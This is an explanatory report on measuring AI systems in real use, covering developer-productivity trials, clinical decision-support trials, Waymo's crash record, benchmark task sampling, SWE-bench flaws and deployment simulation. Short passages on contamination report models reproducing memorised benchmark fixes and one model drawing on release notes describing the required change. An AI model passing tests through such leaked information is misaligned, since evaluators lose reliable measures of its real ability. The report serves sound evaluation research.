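An operator's records rarely show whether a system makes people better at their jobs. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested this in a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025. The developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task, and the developers recorded how long the work took. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

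The tasks were real and the assignment was random, so the study is good evidence about the tasks that developers submitted, but weaker evidence about their work as a whole. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant described holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Large, open-ended tasks were also left out because they were hard to describe for the study, though AI might have helped more with them.

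This problem grew in METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

By then, many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those in the study said they had kept some tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The average saving is 20%. If the developer leaves those two out to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, the measured saving will be 5%.

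Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. One completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much developers' speed had improved since early 2025. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside re-analysis, estimates a speed-up of up to 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high estimate. This result shows how much selection could change the estimate, but does not establish the true speed-up.

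METR is considering several new designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, could improve compliance. Assigning whole developers to work with or without AI would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit, but more of them might refuse to join, and the comparison would have less statistical power. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would also prevent this selection, but the developers would be doing work they didn't choose. METR also plans to use observational data and surveys. METR (2026) introduced one such survey in May. It described observational data from wide deployment as large and relatively cheap but prone to selection effects, and surveys as flawed because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

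### AI Consult in Penda's clinics

Korom and colleagues' study of AI Consult covered almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly assigned the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent physicians judged the clinicians' notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

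Assigning the tool by clinician instead of by patient was important because clinicians learn from it. Over the study, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool. If each clinician had used it for only some patients, they would have applied what they learned to the others too, and the tool's effect would have appeared smaller.

Fewer errors in the notes don't necessarily mean healthier patients. Agweyu and colleagues' trial, which ran from April to July 2025, enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 clinicians and measured patient outcomes directly. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms or an unplanned transfer to a hospital. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics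 and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

Agweyu and colleagues concluded that any benefit is probably modest. But their interval includes a reduction of nearly half, so the trial is also compatible with a useful effect. They had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, allowing for a design effect of 1.5 because patients shared clinicians. With about 90 patients per clinician, a correlation of less than 0.006 is enough to produce a design effect that large.

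The trial did confirm the improvement in the visit notes. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and found that the odds of the recorded diagnosis being appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, so an evaluator who assessed only the notes would have reported a clear success.

Coaching may explain part of the difference between the studies. Korom and colleagues found a 13% reduction in treatment errors while Penda was coaching clinicians and showing them how their use of the alerts compared with their peers'. In the month before the coaching, the reduction was 4% and could have been due to chance. The later trial used no extra incentives. A test in live operation measures the system together with the way an organisation introduces it, so a company that copies only the software may not get the same result.

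Patients bore the risk in both studies, although a clinician always made the final decision. That protection was useful, because an expert panel that reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. There were 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and reviewers attributed none to the tool. But detecting a modest difference in events this rare would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

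### Monitoring after release and Waymo's record

Monitoring after release covers many more cases than a trial can. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, compare it to surveillance of medicines already on the market, which can catch side effects and changes in use that build up over time. The support company could count wrongful refunds every month. An agent with a failure rate at the limit would make 20 in an average month and reach 30 in only about 2% of months. If the company investigates whenever the count reaches 30, it has about a 95% chance of noticing within one month that the rate has doubled.

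Monitoring has no randomly assigned comparison group, so the evaluator has to construct one. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
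|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in those places. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate of injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

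Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. Although the count is small, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. If the observed count is three, the 95% upper limit for the expected count is about nine.

Fatal crashes are so rare that Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in them, and it doesn't report them separately. Its mileage is close to the 275 million miles that RAND calculated would be needed if no one was killed. Waymo also has too few freeway miles for a comparison there, and its cities get no appreciable snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. The record is therefore strong evidence about injuries on city streets in these places, but weak evidence about other kinds of driving.

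Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers because they are part of current traffic. Comparing against it tests whether replacing average human driving with Waymo's would reduce crashes. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, which makes their crash rate difficult to calculate. Waymo chose the methods and published the results itself, though outsiders can check the results against public crash reports, and the basic method has passed peer review.

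Passengers choose to ride in a Waymo car, but pedestrians and other drivers never agreed to share the road with one. Waymo therefore uses methods other than monitoring to decide, before release, whether new software is safe enough. That decision is later checked against the crash record.

### Unreliable grades and missing outcomes

Live cases, unlike most designed tasks, come without a known right answer, and experts may disagree about what it is. In Korom and colleagues' study, two physicians independently judged 1,387 of the visits. Their agreement on whether there had been an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, depending on the type of error, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

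Unreliable grading makes a real improvement look smaller. Let s be the share of errors that the grader catches and t the share of correct cases that the grader passes. If these are the same for both groups, then

$$\text{observed difference} = (s+t-1) \times \text{true difference}$$

Suppose a new version of the support agent cuts wrong answers from 6% to 4%, and the grader catches 80% of wrong answers but also marks 10% of right ones as wrong. The evaluator will see the error rate fall from 14.2% to 12.8%, a reduction of about a tenth, although the true reduction is a third.

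Hiding the system's identity from graders helps keep s and t equal for the two groups. Using more than one grader reduces grading errors. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, two physicians examined each possible treatment failure, and a third made the decision when they couldn't agree.

AI models can grade every case, but they may share the tested system's preferences. When Korom and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade the notes, its grades showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors instead of 13%. The study can't show whether GPT-4.1 graded more consistently or favoured notes that another OpenAI model had influenced.

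Evaluators sometimes cannot find out the outcome. Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits but reached only about 39% of them. Among those in the AI group who answered, 3.8% were not feeling better. Because the outcomes of the rest are unknown, the true figure for that group could be anywhere between 1.5% and 63%. For the later trial, researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 and kept trying those they had missed. They lost contact with only 61 patients from the AI group. Even if treatment had failed for all of them, the group's failure rate would have risen only from 2.2% to 3.4%. When an evaluator cannot follow up with everyone, a small random sample with persistent follow-up is better than a large group of people who happened to answer.

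Complaints are a poor substitute, because people complain about only some failures. The support company will hear from customers whose valid refund requests the agent refused, but not from customers who received money they weren't owed. To find those refunds, it has to check payments against delivery records.

### Self-selected users, new versions and late results

People who choose to use a system differ from those who don't. If the support company lets customers pick between the agent and a human, those with simple questions may pick the agent and make it look better than it is. The company can avoid this by assigning customers at random and comparing everyone by assignment, including those who switch to a human halfway. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis. Agweyu and colleagues used it even though clinicians fully followed only about 20% of the red alerts that the panel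 reviewed. Their result therefore estimates the effect of introducing the tool in clinics, rather than the effect it would have if clinicians always followed its advice.

Combining results from different versions of a system can conceal a decline in performance. Waymo combines crashes from all of its software versions because dividing the miles by version would leave too few for each. Recent versions account for most of the miles, but if a new version drove worse, the good record of earlier ones could obscure this for a while. The best remedy is to keep the system fixed during a test. Where that is impossible, the operator can record which version handled each case, check the newest version separately for common failures, and combine versions only for rare failures.

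Results can also arrive after the system has been replaced. Agweyu and colleagues tested a GPT-4o release from May 2025 and enrolled their last patient in July 2025. Their paper came out on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). They call their result a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. METR's 2025 finding aged even faster, because by early 2026 METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year before.

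A standing experiment can shorten the delay. The support company could permanently send a small random share of its customers to human staff and compare each new version of the agent with the staff. It would not have to recruit participants or set up measurements for each version. Early signs such as audited answers would also arrive before final outcomes, but they can be too optimistic. With AI Consult, for example, the notes were good but the effect on patients was uncertain.

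### Money, time and consent

The AI system itself can be the cheapest part of a field trial. The language model in AI Consult cost four US cents per patient, or less than $200 for everyone in the AI group. The trial also needed research assistants to recruit and telephone patients, and six family physicians to judge the outcomes. METR paid developers $150 an hour in its original trial and $50 in the follow-up. It believes the lower rate made selection worse, so paying less probably made the data less valuable.

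How long a test in real operation takes depends on how common the outcome is and how many people the system serves. Penda's clinics needed about twelve weeks to enrol 9,691 patients. Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week when the company published an earlier safety update, but there is still too little data to determine how the system affects deaths.

Consent takes work and can exclude people. For the randomised trial, both clinicians and patients gave written consent, and about 3% of eligible patients declined. The analysis also excluded 570 patients seen by clinicians who had not agreed to take part. In the earlier rollout, an ethics committee let the researchers rely on Penda's general consent form because the study did not change patients' care. Even so, 22% of eligible visits involved patients who had not agreed to that form. The support company could tell customers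 that they are talking to an AI and let them ask for a human, as long as it keeps those who ask in the group it first assigned them to.

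## Drawing a sample of tasks from real use

An evaluator can use a sample of recorded tasks to test a system on what people really ask of it, without exposing anyone to new mistakes. How good the result is depends on how well the sample matches the use it is meant to represent.

### From a population to graded cases

The evaluator first defines the population, the full set of cases that the result should describe. "Conversations with the support agent" is too vague because it doesn't specify whether to count conversations that a human colleague took over halfway, or those in which the customer said hello and left. The owner has to decide about next month, so the closest available population is every conversation the agent started in the last full month.

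The evaluator then chooses the unit, such as a single reply or a whole conversation, and obtains a list of units to draw from. Survey statisticians call this list a sampling frame. A unit that isn't on the list can't be sampled, so it helps to ask what triggers the system. *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999), a slide from a software-testing course, lists users, external systems and the system itself as triggers. The support agent might also act when the payment service reports a disputed charge or when a nightly job reopens old cases, and a list of customer messages would omit both.

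The draw should be random over the whole list. The first 500 conversations on a Monday morning, for example, would include too many problems from the weekend. Evaluators who care about rare failures can draw some kinds of case more often and weight the results to correct for this.

Before graders see the conversations, someone has to remove names, addresses and payment details. Deleting every conversation that contains such details is easy but distorts the sample. Suppose this removes half of the refund conversations, where customers often mention their bank cards. The agent's measured failure rate would fall from 3.9% to about 3.5%, because it handles refund requests worst. Replacing the real details with invented ones of the same kind avoids this distortion.

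The evaluator should write the grading rule, including which evidence counts, before reading the sample. A parcel that was missing on the day the customer wrote may have arrived by the time a grader looks it up, so graders need the order record and the refund policy as they stood that day.

Finally, the evaluator should record every excluded case and the reason, because exclusions can change the score. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, but evaluators don't always run all of them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes leaving out 16 tasks that didn't run reliably on Epoch's computers, while OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. A model that scores 75% on 477 tasks could score anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500, depending on how it does on the missing 23.

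### How the unit changes the result

The support agent's 3.9% failure rate is a share of conversations. To see what other units would give, suppose that failures are independent, that each failed conversation contains one wrong reply, and that a delivery conversation takes two replies, a product conversation four and a refund conversation ten. Before the company had the agent, its staff spent 2, 5 and 20 minutes respectively on each of these conversations. Of the month's customers, 100,000 wrote once and 20,000 wrote five times.

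| Unit | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | What share of the agent's replies are wrong? | 1.3% |
| Conversation | What share of conversations contain a wrong answer? | 3.9% |
| Customer | What share of customers get at least one wrong answer in a month? | 6.3% |
| Hour of work | What share of the staff's former workload consists of conversations that the agent gets wrong? | 8.3% |

All four figures describe the same agent in the same month. The rate per reply is the lowest because long conversations contain many correct replies around the wrong one. The rate per hour is the highest because the agent is worst at the conversations that used to take longest. A manager deciding how many staff to keep needs the rate per hour, while one worried about losing customers needs the rate per customer.

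Measuring by the amount of money refunded gives yet another result. Suppose fraudsters prefer expensive goods, and in one month the agent pays 9,800 valid refunds averaging $40 and 20 wrongful ones averaging $400. The wrongful refunds are 0.2% of all refunds but 2% of the money refunded.

Mixing units produces a figure that can't be used to answer any of these questions. If an evaluator draws replies at random and then grades the whole conversation around each one, a refund conversation is five times as likely to enter the sample as a delivery conversation, and the measured failure rate would be 6.5%. The evaluator can avoid this by drawing from a list of conversations when measuring a share of conversations.

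### Musa's operational profile

Software engineers were sampling tests by expected use long before language models existed. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, set out a systematic way to work out how customers will use a product, so that developers can divide their effort accordingly. An operational profile is a list of everything the software can do, with the probability of each. *Software Reliability Theory* defines an operation as a group of runs that involve similar processing, which keeps the list to a manageable length.

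*How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (Musa, 1999) gives the operational profile of Fone Follower, a disguised version of a real AT&T call-forwarding service. The profile lists 11 operations. Fax calls make up 15% of use, so the testers gave them 15% of the test cases. Adding a subscriber has a probability of 0.0005, and recovering from a hardware failure 0.000001.

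If 10,000 tests were drawn in proportion to how often each operation occurs in use, there would be only about a 1% chance that any of them tested hardware recovery. But a telephone service that can't recover is useless, so Musa allocated tests by criticality as well as frequency. When tests are allocated this way, the raw pass rate no longer estimates the failure rate in use.

An evaluator who draws conversations at random from the support agent's log gets delivery questions about 70% of the time without having to estimate that share. A written profile is still useful before launch, when there is no log, and as a check on whether use has changed.

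An operational profile can also be wrong. In 1990, Bell Labs researchers used one to test a large industrial system, then compared the reliability they expected with what they measured in a beta test, in which outside users try a product before its general release. The two differed, and *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) attributes the gap to differences between how the testers assumed the system would be used and how real users used it.

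### Testing by frequency of use or looking for faults

Many software engineers thought sampling by use wasted effort. A skilled tester has some idea of where programs break and can test those places directly, so waiting for failures to turn up in ordinary use seems slow. At the other extreme, the Cleanroom method of software development largely replaced the search for faults with careful design, followed by random tests based on expected use. One critic argued that Cleanroom led to false confidence.

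In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini (1998) tried to settle mathematically which testing method is better. Earlier comparisons were based on which method was more likely to find a failure. The 1998 paper compared methods by how often the program would fail in use after developers had fixed everything the tests revealed.

Their model divides a program's failures into regions. A region is a set of inputs that a single repair will fix. Region i has a probability qᵢ of coming up in one use of the program, and a probability dᵢ of coming up in one test by a fault-hunter. After T tests and the resulting repairs, the expected failure rates are

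$$E_{\text{use}} = \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^T, \qquad E_{\text{fault}} = \sum_i q_i(1-d_i)^T$$

A region contributes its full qᵢ if every test misses it and nothing if any test hits it. With only one region, fault-hunting is better when d exceeds q. If tests differ in cost, fault-hunting is better when d times the number of fault-hunting tests the budget allows exceeds q times the number of sampled tests it allows. A designed test that costs ten times as much as a sampled one must therefore be more than ten times as likely to hit the fault to be the better choice.

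When a system has several failure regions, fault-hunters can find many failures but barely reduce the failure rate. Suppose the support agent gives wrong delivery dates around public holidays, which affects 1% of conversations, and also accepts a certain forged email as proof of a lost parcel, which affects 0.001%. A fault-hunting team runs 200 tests that each have a 5% chance of exposing the forgery problem and no chance of exposing the holiday problem. The team will almost certainly find the forgery problem, but fixing it only reduces the failure rate from 1.001% to 1%. A random sample of 200 conversations has an 87% chance of exposing the holiday problem, and the expected failure rate after repairs is about 0.135%.

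This comparison treats all failures as equally harmful. If each forged email costs the company thousands of dollars, the team may have found the problem that matters more. Frankl and colleagues also counted only how often failures occur, but noted that the analysis could be applied to each severity level separately.

Which method is better can also change as testing continues. In one example, a program has 20 failure regions. One comes up once in 1,000 uses, and fault-hunters are good at finding it. The other 19 each come up once in 10,000 uses, and fault-hunters almost never find them. After 400 tests, the expected failure rate is 0.00226 with fault-hunting and 0.00250 with sampling. The rates are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, sampling has reduced the rate to 0.0007, while fault-hunting has left it at 0.0019.

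A tester with good intuition about where faults lie is sometimes more likely than sampling to find a failure, but less likely to bring the failure rate down to a target. In another example, a program has one large failure region with a failure rate of 0.01 and five small ones with rates of 0.001 each. The tester runs six tests, one for each region, with a 50% chance of exposing each small region and a 1% chance of exposing the large one. The chance of finding at least one failure is about 97%, compared with 9% for six sampled tests. But the chance of getting the program's total failure rate down to 0.01 is only 4.1%, slightly worse than the 5.8% from sampling.

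Frankl and colleagues therefore found that no method was generally best for improving a program. But they said that only sampling by use can show how reliable a program is, because the failure rate in fault-hunting tests isn't necessarily related to the failure rate in operation. When a program is already extremely reliable, only fault-hunting offers much hope of finding the remaining failures, but it can't show that the program has become reliable enough.

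Under the model's assumptions, testers notice every failure, and each repair removes a whole region without creating new failures. But retraining a language model or changing an instruction to repair one failure can alter its behaviour on unrelated requests. An evaluator who has used a sample to improve the support agent needs a new sample to measure it, because the developers have adjusted the agent to pass the old one.

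### Private logs

For most purposes, the best list to sample from is the log of the system under test. It contains the actual requests, in roughly the right proportions, along with the earlier messages needed to understand them.

Logs have gaps, though. The support agent's log omits customers who gave up looking for the chat window, and it contains few questions of the kind customers have learned the agent can't answer. If a better version is released, customers may bring it harder problems, and tests drawn from the old version's log would then overstate how well the new one performs in use.

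Outsiders rarely have access to such logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, explain that AI developers can sample their own production data but usually can't share private conversations with academics or safety organisations. The people best placed to check a developer's claims therefore have worse data than the developer does.

Published summaries of logs are a partial substitute. University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?* describes a study that used a survey of over 18,000 Danish workers and data on more than four million prompts to Anthropic's Claude, each matched to a job task in a US government database. The researchers grouped the 100 most common tasks by the abilities they require, and a task could require several. Technical assistance was at 65.1% and reviewing someone's work at 58.9%, yet the researchers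 found no benchmark that tested reviewing. Claude's users aren't a random sample of everyone who uses AI, so the percentages could be quite different for another product, but that is a weaker reason to doubt the gap in testing.

Where real data is too sensitive to obtain, evaluators can ask people who know the work. Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, asked experts in US financial services how their organisations use AI. The uses included writing credit memos and supporting an internal call centre. The researchers then used a language model to expand these uses into 107 detailed scenarios, and people reviewed each stage. This is a good way to learn which kinds of task exist, but it doesn't show how often each one arises.

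### Public conversations

WildChat is a public collection of one million conversations with chatbots, recorded from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a website, and users explicitly agreed to have their conversations released with identifying details removed. Anyone can draw a random sample from it, which makes it valuable to researchers outside the big AI companies.

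A random sample of WildChat represents people who wanted a free chatbot and didn't mind strangers reading what they typed. They may have avoided sensitive subjects. The conversations are also short. Sheahan and Carroll used a random subset of about 100,000 conversations to forecast failure rates in ChatGPT. About 67% of these had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Few of the conversations resemble present-day work in which a model uses tools over many steps.

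Chatbot Arena collects both conversations and judgements. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a ranking. University of Sydney researchers considered its creative-writing section the best available test of creative writing, because people compare open-ended answers side by side. But many visitors come to compare chatbots, so their requests may differ from those they would make at work. A vote also records which answer the visitor liked, which may not be the correct one.

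*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, argued that the ranking was also unfair. Some companies could test many private versions of a model on the Arena and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, which could help them train models to please its voters. The Arena's operators replied that their policy on testing unreleased models was public and open to every developer, and that such testing helps developers find the version people like best.

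Both sides are partly right. If 27 versions are equally good, their highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true value, purely by luck. Scoring the released model only on new votes removes that luck, but not the advantage of having tuned a model to the tastes of Arena visitors, which may not carry over to other users.

### Catalogues of paid work

Another approach is to draw tasks from the work people are paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, chosen because they pay high total wages and consist mostly of computer work. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, of which OpenAI published 220. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

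The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published a month later, consists of 240 freelance projects, mostly from the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include design, animation and architecture work, and took the freelancers an average of about 29 hours each. Graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

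At launch, the best model on GDPval matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index produced acceptable work for 2.5% of projects. Both figures are about a year old, and scores change quickly. OpenAI reported 70.9% on GDPval for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The gap at launch shows how much scores depend on the catalogue that tasks are drawn from. GDPval's tasks are shorter and come with clear instructions, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects often require several kinds of media. The two benchmarks also use different grading rules.

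Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index measures the share of paid work that AI can do. GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation, so its average gives a small occupation as much weight as a large one. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require working with a client or a team. A company could better estimate the share of its own work that AI can do by listing its employees' tasks and weighting each by the hours they spend on it.

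### How making a task gradable distorts the sample

Real tasks rarely come with both a clear problem statement and a reliable way to check the answer. Evaluators have to keep only the tasks that have both, or add what is missing, and either choice changes the sample.

SWE-bench, the best-studied case, collects resolved problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, together with the code changes that fixed them. A model is given the report and the old code and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. Some of those tests rejected correct fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had expert engineers review 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

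OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults survived this review. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers examining each one. At least 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one task's tests required a function name that the problem report didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the problem report didn't describe. One such task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three faults.

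OpenAI audited only tasks that were hard for the model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500. If all the other tasks were sound, a model that solved every one of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher reviewed those more closely and judged 200 broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Any broken tasks that the filter missed would raise that figure.

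Some of the faults raise scores, because weak tests let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. By then, the best models had reached 80.3%. If 30% of tasks are broken and a model fails only 19.7%, it must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. The score alone doesn't show how many of those passes reflect complete work.

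OpenAI traces the trouble to how the reports and tests were written. Programmers wrote them for one another, often during long discussions, and intended the tests to confirm one particular change. A task taken out of that discussion lacks information that the original programmer had. The support agent's log has the same problem when a customer refers to an earlier phone call that isn't in the record.

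Work that passes a test may also fall short of what the job requires. In 2026, METR asked maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written fixes. The maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The models had no chance to respond to criticism and try again, as a human contributor would, so the finding is better evidence about the automatic grading than about what the models could achieve with feedback.

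An evaluator can limit these distortions by checking a random selection of passes as well as failures, because auditing only failures will find tests that are too strict but miss those that are too lenient. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, reviewers had to form their own view of a task before seeing the automated analysis, which made them less likely to defer to it.

### Staleness, contamination and consent

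A sample becomes outdated because people start using the system differently. Suppose that after a holiday season, refund requests rise from 5% to 10% of the support company's conversations and delivery questions fall from 70% to 65%. The agent's failure rate would rise from 3.9% to 4.8% even though the agent had not changed, and a sample from before the holidays would not reflect this. The company can address this by regularly drawing a new sample and dating it. It can keep the old sample for comparing versions of the agent, but it should use the new one to estimate how often customers get wrong answers now.

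Contamination, which means that a model was trained on the test material, is a particular danger for tasks taken from public sources. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies for memorized details of SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 turns per task. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning for one of them used information from release notes that described the required change.

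Benchmark makers can mark test material with a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find copies and filter them out of their training data. They can also put the files behind a password. Both methods depend on everyone cooperating, and neither helps when the tasks come from public code that is valuable for training anyway. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, as in GDPval, although these cost more to produce and grade. The support company's log is private, but the company can contaminate its own test by training a new agent on the same conversations. It should set aside all the conversations of some randomly chosen customers and never train on them. If it set aside single conversations instead, the same missing parcel could appear in both the training data and the test, because a customer may have several conversations about it.

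Asking for consent changes who is in the sample. WildChat's users agreed to publication, which is fair to them but leaves out everyone who would have refused. A company can often avoid leaving these people out by keeping the conversations inside its own systems, removing personal details and publishing only totals, as Sheahan and Carroll did with ChatGPT's production data. Customers should still know that staff may review their conversations, and the law may require the company to ask for their consent. If it does ask, it should approach a random sample of customers instead of waiting for volunteers, and compare those who refuse with those who agree using data it already has, such as the share who requested a refund.

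## Replaying past use with a new system

An evaluator can test a new system by replaying cases from an old system's log, which means giving the new system the recorded inputs and judging its responses. The support company could take several thousand customer messages from last month's log, have a new version of the agent reply to them, and grade the replies. No customer would see these replies, and the company would learn how well the new version handles real requests in their real proportions.

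### Where a replay stops working

Suppose a customer reported a missing parcel, the old agent asked for the order number, and the customer typed it in. The new agent finds the order by itself and asks whether a neighbour might have the parcel. The log contains no answer to that question. The customer's next recorded message is an order number that the new agent didn't ask for, so the rest of the conversation is no longer a realistic test. Tools cause the same problem. If the new agent requests a delivery photograph from the courier and the old one never did, the log contains no photograph to return.

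In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) studied how Microsoft's Bing search engine places adverts and worked out the general condition for replay. A replay works if the evaluator knows every causal step between what changes and what is measured. Engineers can replay labelled images to a new image classifier because the classifier names the object and a formula compares that name with the label. But a new model for scoring adverts changes which adverts appear, and users then decide whether to click. The engineers could recompute the choice of adverts but not the clicks, because they didn't know exactly how users decide.

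By this condition, the support company can use a replay to learn whether the agent's next reply follows the refund policy, because the reply goes straight to a grader. The replay can't show whether the customer would have been satisfied.

Bottou and colleagues' way round this was to build some randomness into the live system and reweight the log afterwards. Suppose the old agent asks for a photograph of the damage in a randomly chosen 20% of refund conversations. Of the honest customers, 10% give up when asked and 2% give up otherwise, so the log shows 3.6% giving up overall. To estimate what would happen if a new version asked 60% of the time, the evaluator multiplies each recorded outcome by an importance weight:

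$$w = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)}$$

Here x is the case and a is the action the agent took. Conversations with a photograph request get a weight of 0.6/0.2, or 3, and the others get 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The estimate is then 6.8%. It uses real customers' reactions, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess them.

Bottou and colleagues checked the method on 22 million Bing result pages. For five weeks, Bing randomly raised or lowered the threshold that an advert must clear to appear above the search results. They used those pages to estimate what would have happened with thresholds about 18% lower. Bing also lowered the thresholds by that amount on a separate share of traffic, and the measurements there closely matched the estimates. The estimates became much less certain outside the range of thresholds that Bing had tried.

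The method can't evaluate an action that the old system never took. It therefore works poorly for whole replies, since two language models rarely write the same paragraph and the log would contain almost nothing to reweight. It suits choices from a short list, such as whether to ask for a photograph. The method also assumes that people don't adapt to the change. For example, fraudsters who learn that the agent usually wants a photograph may start sending fake ones.

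### Deployment simulation step by step

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, limit the problem by regenerating only one response per conversation. They work at OpenAI, and their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
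2. Give each of these beginnings to the candidate model, in a setting as close as possible to the real product, and record its next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and calculate how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real responses and compare the rates.

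The forecast is the simulated rate, and the rate after release is the realised rate. For a failure of kind c, a candidate model X and a current model Y, they are

$$r_c(X \to Y) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_Y}\big[g_c(h, X_{\text{sim}}(h))\big], \qquad r_c(X) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_X}\big[g_c(h, X_{\text{real}}(h))\big]$$

Here h is the beginning of a conversation. D_Y is the distribution of beginnings in the current model's traffic, and D_X is the distribution in the candidate's traffic once it is in use. X_sim(h) and X_real(h) are the candidate's responses in the simulation and in the real product. The grader's verdict, g_c, is 1 if the response shows the failure and 0 if it doesn't.

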